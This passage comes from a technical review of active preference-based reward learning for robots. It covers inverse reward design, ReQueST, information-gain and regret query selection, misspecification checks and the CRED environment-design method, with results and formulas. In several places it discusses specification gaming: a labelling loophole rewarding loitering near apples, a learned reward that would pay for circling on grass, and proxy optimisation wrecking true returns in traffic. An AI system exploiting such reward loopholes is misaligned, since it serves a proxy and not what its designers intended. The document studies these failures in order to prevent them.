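The method would not have helped in the first town. The rival rewards there produce the same routes, so a designer who compared them would see no difference. A feature query would not help either. The owner could set the grass weight to 0, but the formula uses only the behaviour that the chosen weights produce in training, so the answer would be lost. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, and they propose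 actively choosing environments as a remedy. They also had no human designers, and people may find it hard to judge whole reward functions, particularly when two candidates produce very different bad behaviour.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, extended the method to several environments, with the designer answering the same query separately in each. On 12-by-12 grids with simulated answers, the original method approached the best possible performance after about 50 queries in one environment but never fully identified the true reward. The extended version identified it after 30 answers with five environments at a time and five queries for each group, and after 10 answers with ten environments at a time. Liampas also tried asking for one verdict on a whole group of environments to save effort, but the belief then failed to settle on any reward. A reward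 can work well in one environment and badly in the next, so an overall verdict is hard to interpret. To reduce computation, Liampas used one of the weaker query-selection methods in both versions, so the original method might have done better with a stronger one.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) also built on *Inverse Reward Design*, but let the computer propose the next environment. The designer then wrote a reward that worked there. In a driving simulator, 14 robotics experts produced rewards that led to fewer violations, such as collisions, with this method than with random or crowded scenes. The useful scenes often looked easy. In one, the current reward caused a crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

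### Labelling behaviour that has not happened

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) went beyond the training environment in a different way. Their method, ReQueST, generates hypothetical behaviour for a person to evaluate. They show why this is useful with a moral dilemma in which a runaway train will hit the people on its track unless the driver diverts it to another. A driver who wants to minimise deaths and one who refuses to cause a death by acting will make the same choice if either track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. Data from only those situations leave the driver's values undecided. The useful question is about a rarer case, in which the other track has at least one person on it but fewer than the current track.

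The person does not compare trajectories. A query shows one invented trajectory, and the person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Fixed rewards go with the labels, for example 1, −10 and 0. A group of four neural networks learns to predict the labels. To invent a trajectory ξ, the computer maximises

J(ξ) + λ × log p(ξ)

Here p(ξ) is the probability of the trajectory according to a model of how the environment behaves, and λ sets how realistic the invention has to be. J is one of four goals, each of which produces its own queries:

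- The four networks disagree as much as possible, so that the label is likely to change them.
- The predicted reward is as high as possible, which exposes behaviour that the networks overrate.
- The predicted reward is as low as possible, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour.
- The trajectory is as different as possible from those already labelled.

The high-reward queries address specification gaming by showing the person which behaviour the reward model rates highly before a robot acts on it. In one task, an agent had to travel from the lower left corner of a square map to a goal region. The early demonstrations moved up and to the right, and the reward model extrapolated from them, giving high rewards to points far beyond the goal. This resembles the error of the feeding arm that moved its spoon past the mouth. Here, however, the invented queries targeted the overrated corner, the simulated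 user labelled it neutral, and the error disappeared.

The same map contained a trap in the upper right. The agent rarely went there in training, but in the test it started in that corner and had to get round the trap. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared this with two methods limited to feedback on behaviour the agent had carried out in training. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

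The contrast is less impressive than the figures make it look, because Reddy and colleagues designed the task to check that the method worked. They set λ to zero and made each query a single jump from the start to any point on the map, even one the agent could not reach. The rival methods had almost no chance of asking about the trap. When the computer picked points on the map at random, it learned more slowly, which suggests that leaving the training environment mattered more than the exact choice of query. When training and test conditions were the same, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse.

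ReQueST also did better on handwritten digits, with 5 to 9 in training and 0 to 4 in the test. But the model that generated its images had already been trained on all ten digits, which is like giving the delivery robot a map of the second town. In a car-racing game with camera images, ReQueST again beat its rivals, mainly because the rivals seldom drove off the road and so learned little about doing so. Realistic queries worked best in that game, since a person can hardly label a picture that makes no sense. But a model trained only on the first town would rate a lawn without a playground as very improbable, so a strong demand for realism would keep the robot from asking about one.

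Programs supplied the labels in all three tasks. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the idea with paid contractors and a first-person simulated world. The agent had to eat three apples without falling off the edge of an arena. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring safely, and a neural network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching clips generated by the network and drawing a curve of how good each moment was.

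The resulting agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved randomly. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward ate all three, but it fell off more than 900 times during training, even in the best case. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, and nearly all of them were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The original method's labels, which were only good, unsafe and neutral, did not carry over well. The agent trained with them barely managed one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten.

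The curves also had a loophole, because contractors drew higher values the closer the agent came to an apple. The best policy would have been to walk up to one and stay there, so Rahtz and colleagues wrote an extra reward by hand for the moment when a nearby apple vanishes. They leave physical robots to future work but describe a difficulty with tasks where a gripper holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor. The situation can go from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so careful exploration provides few examples of coming close to disaster, and the network has little data from which to learn what a dropped cup looks like.

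## Choosing the comparison that teaches most

Answering questions takes people's time, so a robot should avoid comparisons that teach it little. In active preference learning, a computer scores each possible question, and the robot asks the one with the highest score. Choosing how to score questions has proved difficult, because a question can score well and still teach the robot little or nothing useful.

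### Removing as many weights as possible

Much of this work builds on *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which used a simulated driving task. Each question showed two short drives by the same car, with the same starting position and the same movements by a second car nearby. The computer designed the drives, the starting position and the second car's movements from scratch. The reward's five features covered staying on the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading and avoiding the other car.

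At first, the robot treats all weight vectors with a length of at most 1 as equally likely. These vectors fill a ball, and each answer makes those on one side of a plane less likely. Sadigh and colleagues chose the question that removes the most volume, meaning the most probability before the computer rescales the belief to add up to 1:

score = the smaller of E[1 − P(A | w)] and E[1 − P(B | w)]

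Here E is the average over the belief. The first quantity is the volume that the answer "A" would remove, and the second is the volume that "B" would remove. The score is the smaller of the two, so either answer removes at least that much. Since the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, the score equals the probability of the less likely answer. It is highest, at 0.5, when both answers are equally likely under the robot's belief.

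In the experiments in Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), a program with known weights answered the questions without errors, and after 200 questions the belief was concentrated near those weights. The method learned significantly faster than two alternatives. One compared the best drives for two weight vectors drawn at random from the belief, and the other chose the highest-scoring question from a fixed list. The advantage over the fixed list disappeared when a question could be any difference in features, whether or not a car could produce it. Designing questions from scratch therefore seems to help because a list covers the possible drives poorly.

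People also used the method, each answering ten questions. Their answers adjusted a shared starting belief that already favoured certain weights. They preferred the resulting driving to driving based on altered weights. However, most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that ten answers can capture one person's taste. Sadigh suspects that the limits of the features and the simulator caused this similarity, and the shared starting belief may also have contributed.

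Bıyık and Sadigh found that designing a driving question took an average of 79 seconds. They reduced this to about 5 seconds by choosing ten questions at a time from a large precomputed set. But the robot then needs more answers, because it cannot use the first answer in a batch to choose the other nine questions. In their study with ten people, 70 questions were enough for sensible steering. By 150 questions, the learned weights also showed differences between people. One participant preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses.

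### Questions that nobody can answer

Suppose a household robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal leads to a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. That choice divides the possible speeds in half, but nobody could see the difference between the two options. A choice between 3 and 7 would divide the speeds at the same point and be much easier to answer.

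A question that shows the same trajectory twice provably gets the highest possible volume-removal score. The person can only guess, so each answer has probability 0.5 whatever the weights are. The update halves the probability of every weight vector, which counts as removing half the volume. Rescaling then restores the original belief, so the robot learns nothing.

This also weakens a guarantee in Sadigh's dissertation. Choosing the best question one at a time removes at least 95 per cent as much volume as the best possible strategy, provided the robot asks three times as many questions. But the guarantee covers only the volume removed, not how much the robot learns. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the method had worked in practice because the computer's search was imperfect. It tended to stop at a question that was better than similar ones but not the best overall, and such questions can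 be informative.

### Information gain

Their replacement subtracts the uncertainty that would remain about the answer even if the robot knew the person's reward:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an answer with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the answer is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. A good question makes the first term of the gain large, because the robot cannot predict the answer, and the second term small, because the person would answer confidently whichever possible reward is correct.

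In the two-town example from the previous section, the robot has two equally likely rewards, one that penalises playgrounds and one that penalises grass. In the second town, these rewards give the answer "B" probabilities of 0.881 and 0.0025, which average 0.442, so the entropy of the answer is 0.99 bits. If the robot knew the reward, the entropy would be 0.53 bits under one reward and 0.03 under the other, or 0.28 on average. The gain is 0.99 − 0.28 = 0.71 bits.

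| Question | Volume-removal score | H(answer) | Average H(answer) if the reward is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second town, route A or B | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| First town, short cut or detour | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| The same route twice | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

First-town questions can't help the robot distinguish between the two rewards, because both give the same probabilities for the answers to those questions. These questions could still teach the robot about other weights, such as the one for length.

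We can also get the 0.71 bits by calculating how much the answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward. With two equally likely rewards, the robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The answer "B" would leave 0.03 bits, and "A" would leave 0.49 because it could be a mistake. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.29 bits, which is 0.71 bits less than the robot started with.

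Bıyık and colleagues also use the gain to decide when to stop. They set a threshold for each question, based for example on the time it takes the person to answer, and the robot stops when no question has a gain above its threshold. In the second town, a robot with a threshold of 0.1 bits per question would stop after the answer "B". In the first town, a robot that was unsure only about grass and playgrounds would stop before asking anything, even though it still had a full bit of uncertainty. Stopping can therefore mean that the available questions are useless, and it isn't evidence that the robot has found the right reward.

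### Easier questions in simulation and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on an abstract control problem and three simulated robots: a car, a device that tosses an object into baskets, and Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. They drew 100 sets of true weights at random, and a program answered the comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise. Learning was markedly faster with information gain in all four tasks. The table shows the average number of wrong answers, in which the program chose the trajectory with the lower true return.

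| Task | Information gain | Volume removal | Information gain, with "about equal" | Volume removal, with "about equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Car | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

In the last two columns, the simulated users could also say that the trajectories were about equal. With this test's settings, a user would say so 46 per cent of the time when the returns were equal and 10 per cent of the time when they differed by 3. Users chose this option less often with information gain, for example 6.3 times against 11.4 in the control problem. In the three robot tasks, learning was slower when the computer discarded these answers, so an honest "about equal" is informative too.

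Questions chosen at random produced only slightly more wrong answers than questions chosen by information gain. A question can be easy because one trajectory is obviously bad, in which case the robot could have predicted the answer.

Fifteen people then answered questions about the car and the tossing task, and twelve about a physical Fetch robot. In each task, people answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the car and tossing tasks, they were significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell an information-gain pair apart. At the end of those two tasks, they saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). This last result matters most because the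 program in the simulations made exactly the kind of mistakes that the formula assumes, and real people may make different ones.

Bıyık and colleagues also gave a proof that choosing questions one at a time is nearly as informative as choosing the best possible sequence. The proof may be wrong, since *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) cites a later paper by several of Bıyık's group as noting that no such guarantee is known.

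### Weights that do not change the behaviour

Information gain counts the same reduction in uncertainty equally for every weight, even a weight that has no effect on what the robot will do. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, drew 3,000 random weight vectors for the driving task. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting drives clustered around a few values, because many weight vectors led to the same or nearly the same drive.

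They therefore choose questions by regret, which measures how much worse a path is than the best one. They work with costs, which are returns with the sign reversed:

regret of path P under weights w = cost of P under w / lowest possible cost under w

The computer looks for two plausible weight vectors where the best path for each performs poorly under the other. For each pair, it adds the two regrets and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both vectors. It then shows the person the two best paths from the pair with the highest result.

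In the second town, route A costs 7 under the true reward and the best route costs 5, so route A's regret is 7/5 = 1.4. Route B costs 9 under the rival reward and the best route costs 3, so route B's regret is 9/3 = 3. The sum is 4.4. In the first town, both rewards lead to the detour, so both regrets are 1 and the sum is 2, the lowest possible value. In this example, regret and information gain rank the two towns the same way.

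In simulations, Wilde and colleagues found that their method learned the desired behaviour more efficiently than a leading alternative and asked easier questions. The paths it asks a person to compare score very differently under the rewards the robot is considering, so the person is less likely to confuse them. But Ellis and colleagues point out that the method must compute the best trajectory for any weights it considers. That computation is quick for a choice between a few routes but can be very slow for a robot arm.

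*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) applies a similar idea while a car is driving. When the better manoeuvre depends on how aggressively the person likes to drive, and the car hasn't learned this, it prompts the person to choose between slowing down and overtaking.

### Asking only about differences that matter

Ellis and colleagues let the engineer decide what counts as a difference between two rewards. The engineer supplies a function f that is high when two rewards are alike for the intended purpose. The score of a question is then

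score = the sum, over both answers, of P(answer) × E[f(R_w, R_w′)]

where w and w′ are two weight vectors drawn independently from the belief after that answer. The score is high if any two rewards that remain plausible would be likely to agree. The computer never needs the true reward, and a rearrangement of the formula saves it from drawing new samples for every possible answer. Information gain is a special case, with f set to the logarithm of the probability of w after the answer.

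Suppose the delivery robot is also unsure whether its owner minds cobbled streets, with both possibilities equally likely, and the robot will work in a town without cobbles. A question about cobbles with a perfectly reliable answer would gain 1 bit, while the question about playgrounds would gain 0.71, so a robot that maximizes information gain would ask about cobbles. Let f be 1 if two rewards lead to the same route in the town where the robot will work, and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two rewards drawn from the robot's belief lead to the same route half the time. The question about cobbles leaves this at 0.50, but the question about playgrounds raises it to 0.89.

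Their experiments use three versions of f. One measures whether two rewards predict the same answers to comparisons, and another measures whether they rank a set of trajectories similarly. The third uses EPIC, the distance between rewards that Tien and colleagues applied to the assistive arms. For the first two, the engineer can supply trajectories from the setting where the robot will work, even if people answer questions about a different setting.

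Ellis and colleagues tested this transfer in Assistive Gym, where a simulated feeding arm had to learn where to hold a spoon. The questions showed a Sawyer arm, but the reward was meant for a Jaco arm, which moves differently. The true reward depended on the distance from the end of the arm to goal positions that the robot had to learn. Over 100 repetitions, all three versions learned rewards that fitted the Jaco arm better than information gain did on each of the three measures.

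In a test with artificial data, trajectories had 15 features, 10 of which were distributed differently in the new setting. Information gain again did worse than the two versions the researchers could test there. Across their experiments, including judging the quality of written comments, they report improvements of up to 85 per cent in learning rewards for new settings.

These results compare learned rewards with true ones, and the learned rewards were not tested on an arm feeding a person. A program answered the questions, and about 95 per cent of its answers matched the true reward. Every candidate reward also had the right general form, with only the goal positions unknown, whereas the network in Tien and colleagues' feeding arm had learned the wrong form. The method also works only if the new setting is known in advance. Its questions still come from the original setting, so it could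 not have helped a robot confined to the first town.

### When the person cares about something the robot does not measure

All these scores are averages over the rewards the robot considers possible. If none of those rewards describes what the person wants, the robot can still score every question, choose the best one and become more certain with each answer, as happened when Mindermann and colleagues' method left out combinations of features.

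One response is to allow more kinds of reward. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, returned to the driving task and added a feature that a neural network learned from the comparisons. The larger model predicted answers better than the hand-written features alone and produced distinct results for each user, whereas the weights in Sadigh's study were nearly identical. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function. Neither change helps if the robot measures nothing related to what the person cares about, such as street noise.

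In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues looked for a way to detect the problem. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm down to keep the cup close to the table. None of the robot's possible rewards depends on distance from the table. An ordinary method would still treat the push as evidence for one of those rewards, and the arm might change its behaviour in a way the person never wanted.

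Their method works with demonstrations and physical corrections, and assumes that

P(person's input | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the resulting motion under θ)

θ stands for the weights, and β measures how closely the person's actions follow them. The actions are random when β is 0 and almost perfect when it is very large. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with θ. If some θ explains the push well, the estimate of β is high. If the push looks like a poor choice under every θ, the estimate of β is low for all of them, which suggests that the model is missing something.

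The same idea can apply to comparisons. Suppose the robot asks ten questions, each comparing two routes, and every reward it considers scores one route 3 points above the other. The owner, who is choosing the quieter street, picks the higher-scoring route only five times. These ten answers have a probability of about 0.0000002 if β is 1 and about 0.001, roughly 5,000 times as high, if β is 0. The robot should conclude that none of the rewards it considers explains the owner's choices.

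The robot could not determine why, since an owner who answers carelessly produces the same pattern. It also could not use information gain to choose its next question, because when β is 0, both terms of the formula equal 1 bit and every question about the weights has a gain of zero. Someone has to find out what is missing, perhaps by asking people to name their own criteria for judging a robot, as Torne and colleagues did in a 2026 experiment.

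Sadigh's dissertation uses comparisons to check an autonomous car's learned model of another driver's reward. The check allows for a feature the designers may have overlooked. Suppose the learned reward puts drive A 0.3 below drive B, but the person prefers A. The errors in the two returns must then differ by more than 0.3. Many such answers give an estimate of how large the errors usually are.

Sadigh used 100 answers to set the likely error at 0.1. The computer then searched for the most harmful thing the other driver might do if the learned reward was wrong by no more than that. The car's plan for changing lanes stayed safe up to an error of 0.11, but its plan for crossing an intersection became unsafe at 0.025. The calculation assumes that people answer without mistakes and that the errors in different drives are independent. A missing feature would break the second assumption, because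 it causes similar errors in all the drives where it matters.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their check can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when the robot considers many kinds of reward. Each input may then fit some reward, and only a large and varied set of inputs would show that no single reward fits them all. Their experiments covered only motion planning with a few features. The check is also likely to fail when the missing feature varies with one that the robot measures. If the quiet streets are also the ones without grass, a penalty on grass will predict the owner's answers well and the estimate of β will stay high.

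## Inventing environments to ask better questions

A robot that can ask only about routes in the first town will never learn whether its owner minds grass or playgrounds. In July 2025, Tung and colleagues published the first version of CRED (counterfactual reasoning and environment design), a method that lets the computer change the town. The computer searches for a scene and two trajectories through it that together give a high information gain. The scene need not exist, since the person only sees two routes drawn on a simulated map. Their extended version, from March 2026, added new tasks and a study with people.

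### Earlier work on choosing environments

Sadigh and colleagues had already let the computer choose the starting position and the other car's movements in their driving questions, and He and Dragan had it propose whole road scenes to a reward designer. The closest precedent to CRED used demonstrations. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis let the computer choose the maze in which an expert would next demonstrate the task.

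Their maze had three goal squares and some lava to avoid. An expert always walks to the nearest goal, so repeated demonstrations in one maze never reveal the other two. The computer could add or move obstacles, and it chose the maze T that solves

max over T of [ min over π of E[loss of π in T] ]

The loss is how much less a policy earns than the best policy would, averaged over the robot's belief about the reward. For each maze, the computer finds the policy with the smallest loss. It then picks the maze where that smallest loss is largest. In the run that Buening and colleagues illustrate, three mazes chosen this way revealed all three goals. Neither a fixed maze nor random obstacles did so, and random obstacles sometimes cut the expert off from every goal.

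Chosen environments did not always beat random ones. In simulations with altered gravity and body proportions, a swimming robot scored 69 with chosen environments and 53 with random ones, where 100 means expert performance in unseen conditions. A hopping robot scored 52 with chosen environments and 56 with random ones, and a running robot scored 35 and 40, but both differences were well within the margin of error.

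CRED applies the same idea to comparisons and uses information gain in place of the expected loss.

### Two searches, one inside the other

The inner search takes an environment as given and looks for the best question in it:

1. Draw a large number of weight vectors from the robot's current belief.
2. Keep a smaller number that point in very different directions.
3. Plan the best trajectory for each of these vectors.
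4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of trajectories and return the best pair.

The "counterfactual reasoning" in the name refers to the way each trajectory shows what the robot would do if one particular guess about the person were true.

In step 2, the computer compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The delivery robot's weights of −0.3 for length and −0.8 for grass have a similarity of 1 with weights of −0.15 and −0.4. Both pairs lead to the same routes, so planning for both would waste effort. The robot's weights have a similarity of 0.63 with −0.3 and −0.1, the weights of the owner who barely minds grass. Rewards with different directions can still lead to the same route. In the first town, both rival rewards lead to the detour, so the inner search can offer only the same route twice, and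 the robot learns nothing.

The outer search looks for the environment in which the inner search does best:

max over θ of [ max over ξ_A and ξ_B of F(ξ_A, ξ_B; θ) ]

θ stands for the environment parameters, such as the surface of each street, and F is the information gain. Evaluating even one environment is slow because the computer must plan a trajectory for every weight vector it kept. It also cannot simply follow a gradient to better environments, since changing one street from paving to grass may change the best route abruptly or not at all.

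Tung and colleagues therefore use Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. The computer fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the environments it has tried. For any other environment, the model gives a predicted score μ(θ) and an uncertainty σ(θ). The computer next tries the environment with the highest value of

μ(θ) + κσ(θ)

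where κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose κ is 2. A town with a predicted gain of 0.6 bits and an uncertainty of 0.05 gets 0.7, while an unfamiliar one with a predicted gain of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.3 gets 0.9, so the computer tries the unfamiliar town. After a fixed number of trials, it shows the person the best question it has found. Once the person has answered, both searches start again with the updated belief.

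### Shrinking the space of layouts

Bayesian optimisation works poorly with hundreds of parameters. One of the 2025 tasks used a map of 15 by 15 squares, each with its own terrain, for 225 parameters in total. In a 2026 task, seven objects lie on a table divided into 4 by 4 cells. Each layout is recorded as 112 yes-or-no values, which show whether each object is in each cell. If every object fills one cell and no two share a cell, there are about 58 million possible layouts.

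For both tasks, Tung and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and restore it. For the table, the encoder turns a layout into 20 numbers, and the decoder turns them back into a probability for each object in each cell. Bayesian optimisation then searches over these numbers, and the decoder produces the layout. Nearby numbers tend to give similar layouts, which helps the Gaussian process predict scores.

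Compression did not always help. For a small street network with 36 parameters, Tung and colleagues got better results by searching over the parameters directly. A decoder also tends to produce layouts like those it learned from. If the phone lay beside the laptop in every training layout, the search would probably not find one that separates them, and the robot would face the same ambiguity as in the first town.

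### Unseen grids and streets

The 2025 experiments tested whether a reward learned with invented scenes would work on new maps. In one task, GPT-4 drew four grid maps with brick, gravel, sand and grass, and Tung and colleagues used one for learning and three for testing. In the other, they learned the reward on an artificial network of nine junctions and 12 streets, then tested it on real streets within 500 metres of a chosen point. Distances ranged from 1 to 5 on the artificial network and from 0.9 to 405 on the test map. A program answered the questions for ten simulated users with very different weights.

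Tung and colleagues compared CRED with two main alternatives. One, following Bıyık and colleagues, picked the most informative pair from a set of random runs. The other, adapted from Christiano and colleagues, planned using the average weights in its belief and replaced a quarter of the actions with random ones. Two other methods each used half of CRED. After the last question, they drew weights from the belief, trained policies on them and scored these policies with the true reward. The table shows how much less reward these policies earned than the best policy, and how often they chose the same action as the best policy.

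| Method | Reward lost, grids | Same action, grids | Reward lost, streets | Same action, streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.70% | 98% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Random runs | 4.43% | 92% | 0.33% | 99% |
| Average reward | 6.32% | 93% | 0.62% | 99% |
| Average reward, chosen environments | 4.77% | 92% | 3.49% | 97% |
| Counterfactual reasoning, fixed environment | 4.54% | 92% | 1.72% | 98% |

CRED reached the true reward within 15 questions, while the method with random runs needed about 25 when it reached it at all. CRED was significantly better than every other method on the grids, but none of its advantages was significant on the streets, where there was little room for improvement. Every reward there strongly favoured reaching the destination, so the policies already matched the best one about 90 per cent of the time before the first question.

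On its own, each half of CRED did about as well as random runs on the grids and worse on the streets. A likely reason is that each half needs the other. Even in a new scene, two noisy runs of the same average policy differ mostly by chance, so comparing them isn't a choice between rival preferences. Plans made for rival preferences can also coincide if the scene never changes.

### A lander, a table and a street map

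The 2026 version used three simulated tasks, again with ten simulated users. In the first, a spacecraft lands in the wind. In the second, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table holding fruit, a laptop, a phone and other objects. The third is a delivery through a street network. Tung and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards on a grid of feature values. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

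| Task | Features | What the computer could change | Final correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Vertical speed, horizontal position | Wind strength | .998 |
| Tabletop | Time above each object, path length | Positions of the objects | .979 |
| Navigation | Path length, share of each surface | Surfaces along the shortest path | .906 |

The correlation passed .95 within four questions for the lander and ten for the tabletop. In navigation, it leveled off after about 16. The lander result is the least informative because the robot had only two weights to learn. The method that plans for the average reward stalled at about .6 and stopped finding informative questions after about the eighth. As in 2025, Tung and colleagues tested each half of CRED alone. In every task, each half either ended at a lower correlation than the full method or took longer to learn.

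### Is a search better than random scenes?

Varying the scene at random would be much simpler than running the outer search. To compare the two approaches, Tung and colleagues drew as many random environments as Bayesian optimisation would have tried, and combined them with three ways of producing trajectories: random runs, the average reward and counterfactual reasoning. The combination with counterfactual reasoning is the fairest test of the search, since it differs from CRED only in how it picks the environment. CRED outperformed it in all three tasks.

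CRED also did better than the other two combinations, except in navigation, where random runs in random environments did about as well. Tung and colleagues explain that these runs didn't have to reach the destination, so their features varied more. Each of CRED's trajectories is the best for some plausible reward, and all of them reach the destination. This rules out many odd routes that could distinguish very well between two reward weights. However, a person may find such routes hard to judge, while a simulated user does not.

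*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of selecting environments for demonstrations: choosing them by a form of information gain, and taking each available environment in turn. When the ten training environments were all about equally different from one another, the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations was 2.9 for chosen environments and 3.2 for taking turns. When some training environments largely repeated each other and others were distinct, the losses were 12.6 and 19.6. With 100 random mazes to choose from, 20 demonstrations in chosen mazes worked as well as 100 in mazes taken in turn. Searching for environments is therefore most useful when informative ones are rare.

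Villin and colleagues' method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal, though Buening and colleagues had regarded such mazes as useless. The simulated expert wanders at random when nothing within reach is worth more than anything else, so its wandering reveals that all the reachable squares have the same value. A person in the same maze might instead stop, or assume that the program has a fault.

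### Six questions for 25 people

Tung and colleagues recruited 25 people on a university campus, aged 20 to 39. Each participant used three methods, in random order, on the tabletop and navigation tasks, and answered six questions per task. The baselines were the average-reward method and random trajectories in random environments. Participants saw the two trajectories in each question as arrows drawn over the scene.

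The researchers told participants which preferences to hold. On the tabletop, the arm should avoid passing over electronics. On the map, the robot should avoid crossing asphalt roads, and participants also heard that grass might use more energy. This gave the researchers a true reward to compare with the learned one. The results table shows medians.

| Method | Correlation, tabletop | Correlation, navigation | Mental workload (lower is better) | Ease of choosing, out of 7 |
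|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | .97 | .78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random runs, random environments | .75 | .57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Average reward | .51 | .38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

CRED's correlations were significantly higher than those of both other methods in navigation, and than those of the average-reward method on the tabletop. The tabletop difference from the other method (.97 versus .75) was not significant, which looks odd for such a large gap. Tung and colleagues mention a few outliers, perhaps from participants who didn't follow the instructions, which could explain it. Their test ranks the differences by size, so if 20 people had a correlation 0.2 higher with CRED and five had a larger difference in the other direction, the p-value would be about 0.2.

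The random runs that matched CRED in the navigation simulations did worse than CRED when people judged them. This supports the view that their odd routes are hard to compare. But the study didn't test counterfactual reasoning in random environments, so it doesn't show how much people gained from the search for environments. They may have found CRED's questions easier mainly because both routes went somewhere sensible.

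The assigned preferences make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. The researchers turned the navigation instructions into weights of −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass, −1 for path length and −0.1 each for paving and concrete. Someone told only that grass may use more energy could reasonably give it a much smaller or larger penalty, and the correlation would then fall even if the robot learned that person's view perfectly. The study also doesn't show how well CRED learns people's own preferences, which may be vaguer and less consistent than an instruction to keep away from electronics.

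Six questions may also be too few for the navigation task, where the simulated users needed about 16. The tabletop task was easier in the study than in the simulations, because the study's true reward grouped the objects into fruit, accessories and electronics and so had only four weights.

### A high correlation and a bad route

With the study's navigation weights, a learned reward can correlate strongly with the true reward and still lead the robot to choose a worse route. If every feature covers an equal range on the grid, the correlation between two linear rewards equals the cosine similarity of their weights. Suppose the robot learns every weight correctly except the one for grass, which it sets to 0 instead of −2. The correlation is still .93, higher than CRED's final figure in the navigation simulations. But this robot would take a 300-metre route over grass, with a true return of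 −9, instead of a 400-metre route on paving, with a true return of −4.4.

Now suppose the learned weight for grass is +1.5. The correlation is .79, close to the median of .78 that CRED reached with people. For each 100 metres on grass, the robot would lose 1 for length and gain 1.5, so if it were free to extend its route, it could collect reward by circling on a lawn. Nothing suggests that the participants' answers produced such a reward. Their errors may have been spread harmlessly over several weights, but the median correlation is compatible with either case.

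Laidlaw and colleagues observed this problem in a traffic simulation. Average speed correlated with the true reward, which favoured short journey times, as long as the cars drove roughly as people do. When the researchers optimised average speed without a penalty, the true return fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

Some evidence favours comparing rewards directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, the distance that Tien and colleagues used on the assistive arms. Like CRED, EPIC uses a correlation. In the paper's experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted how well the resulting policies would do, even in unseen environments. The paper also proves a limit on how much worse the best policy for a nearby reward can be, a guarantee that CRED's correlation lacks. *STARC* (2023) disputes the strength of this guarantee, showing that EPIC gives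 no limit on the worst-case loss as *STARC* defines it.

The 2025 tests are better evidence on this point because they used the true reward to score policies trained on the learned ones. On the unseen grids, the policies lost less than 1 per cent of the reward on average, which is evidence against serious gaming on those maps. But the robot knew all the relevant features and the true reward was a weighted sum of them, so only a few weights could be wrong. The feeding arm's reward network, by contrast, could learn the wrong rule for a position it had rarely seen. Nobody has tested whether CRED's questions would have corrected a network like that. Tung and colleagues also ran the rewards learned in the 2026 study on physical robots, but they only showed the runs in a video and did not measure the results.

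If the reward is still uncertain after the last question, training can take that uncertainty into account. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards instead of a single estimate.

### What the invented scenes depend on

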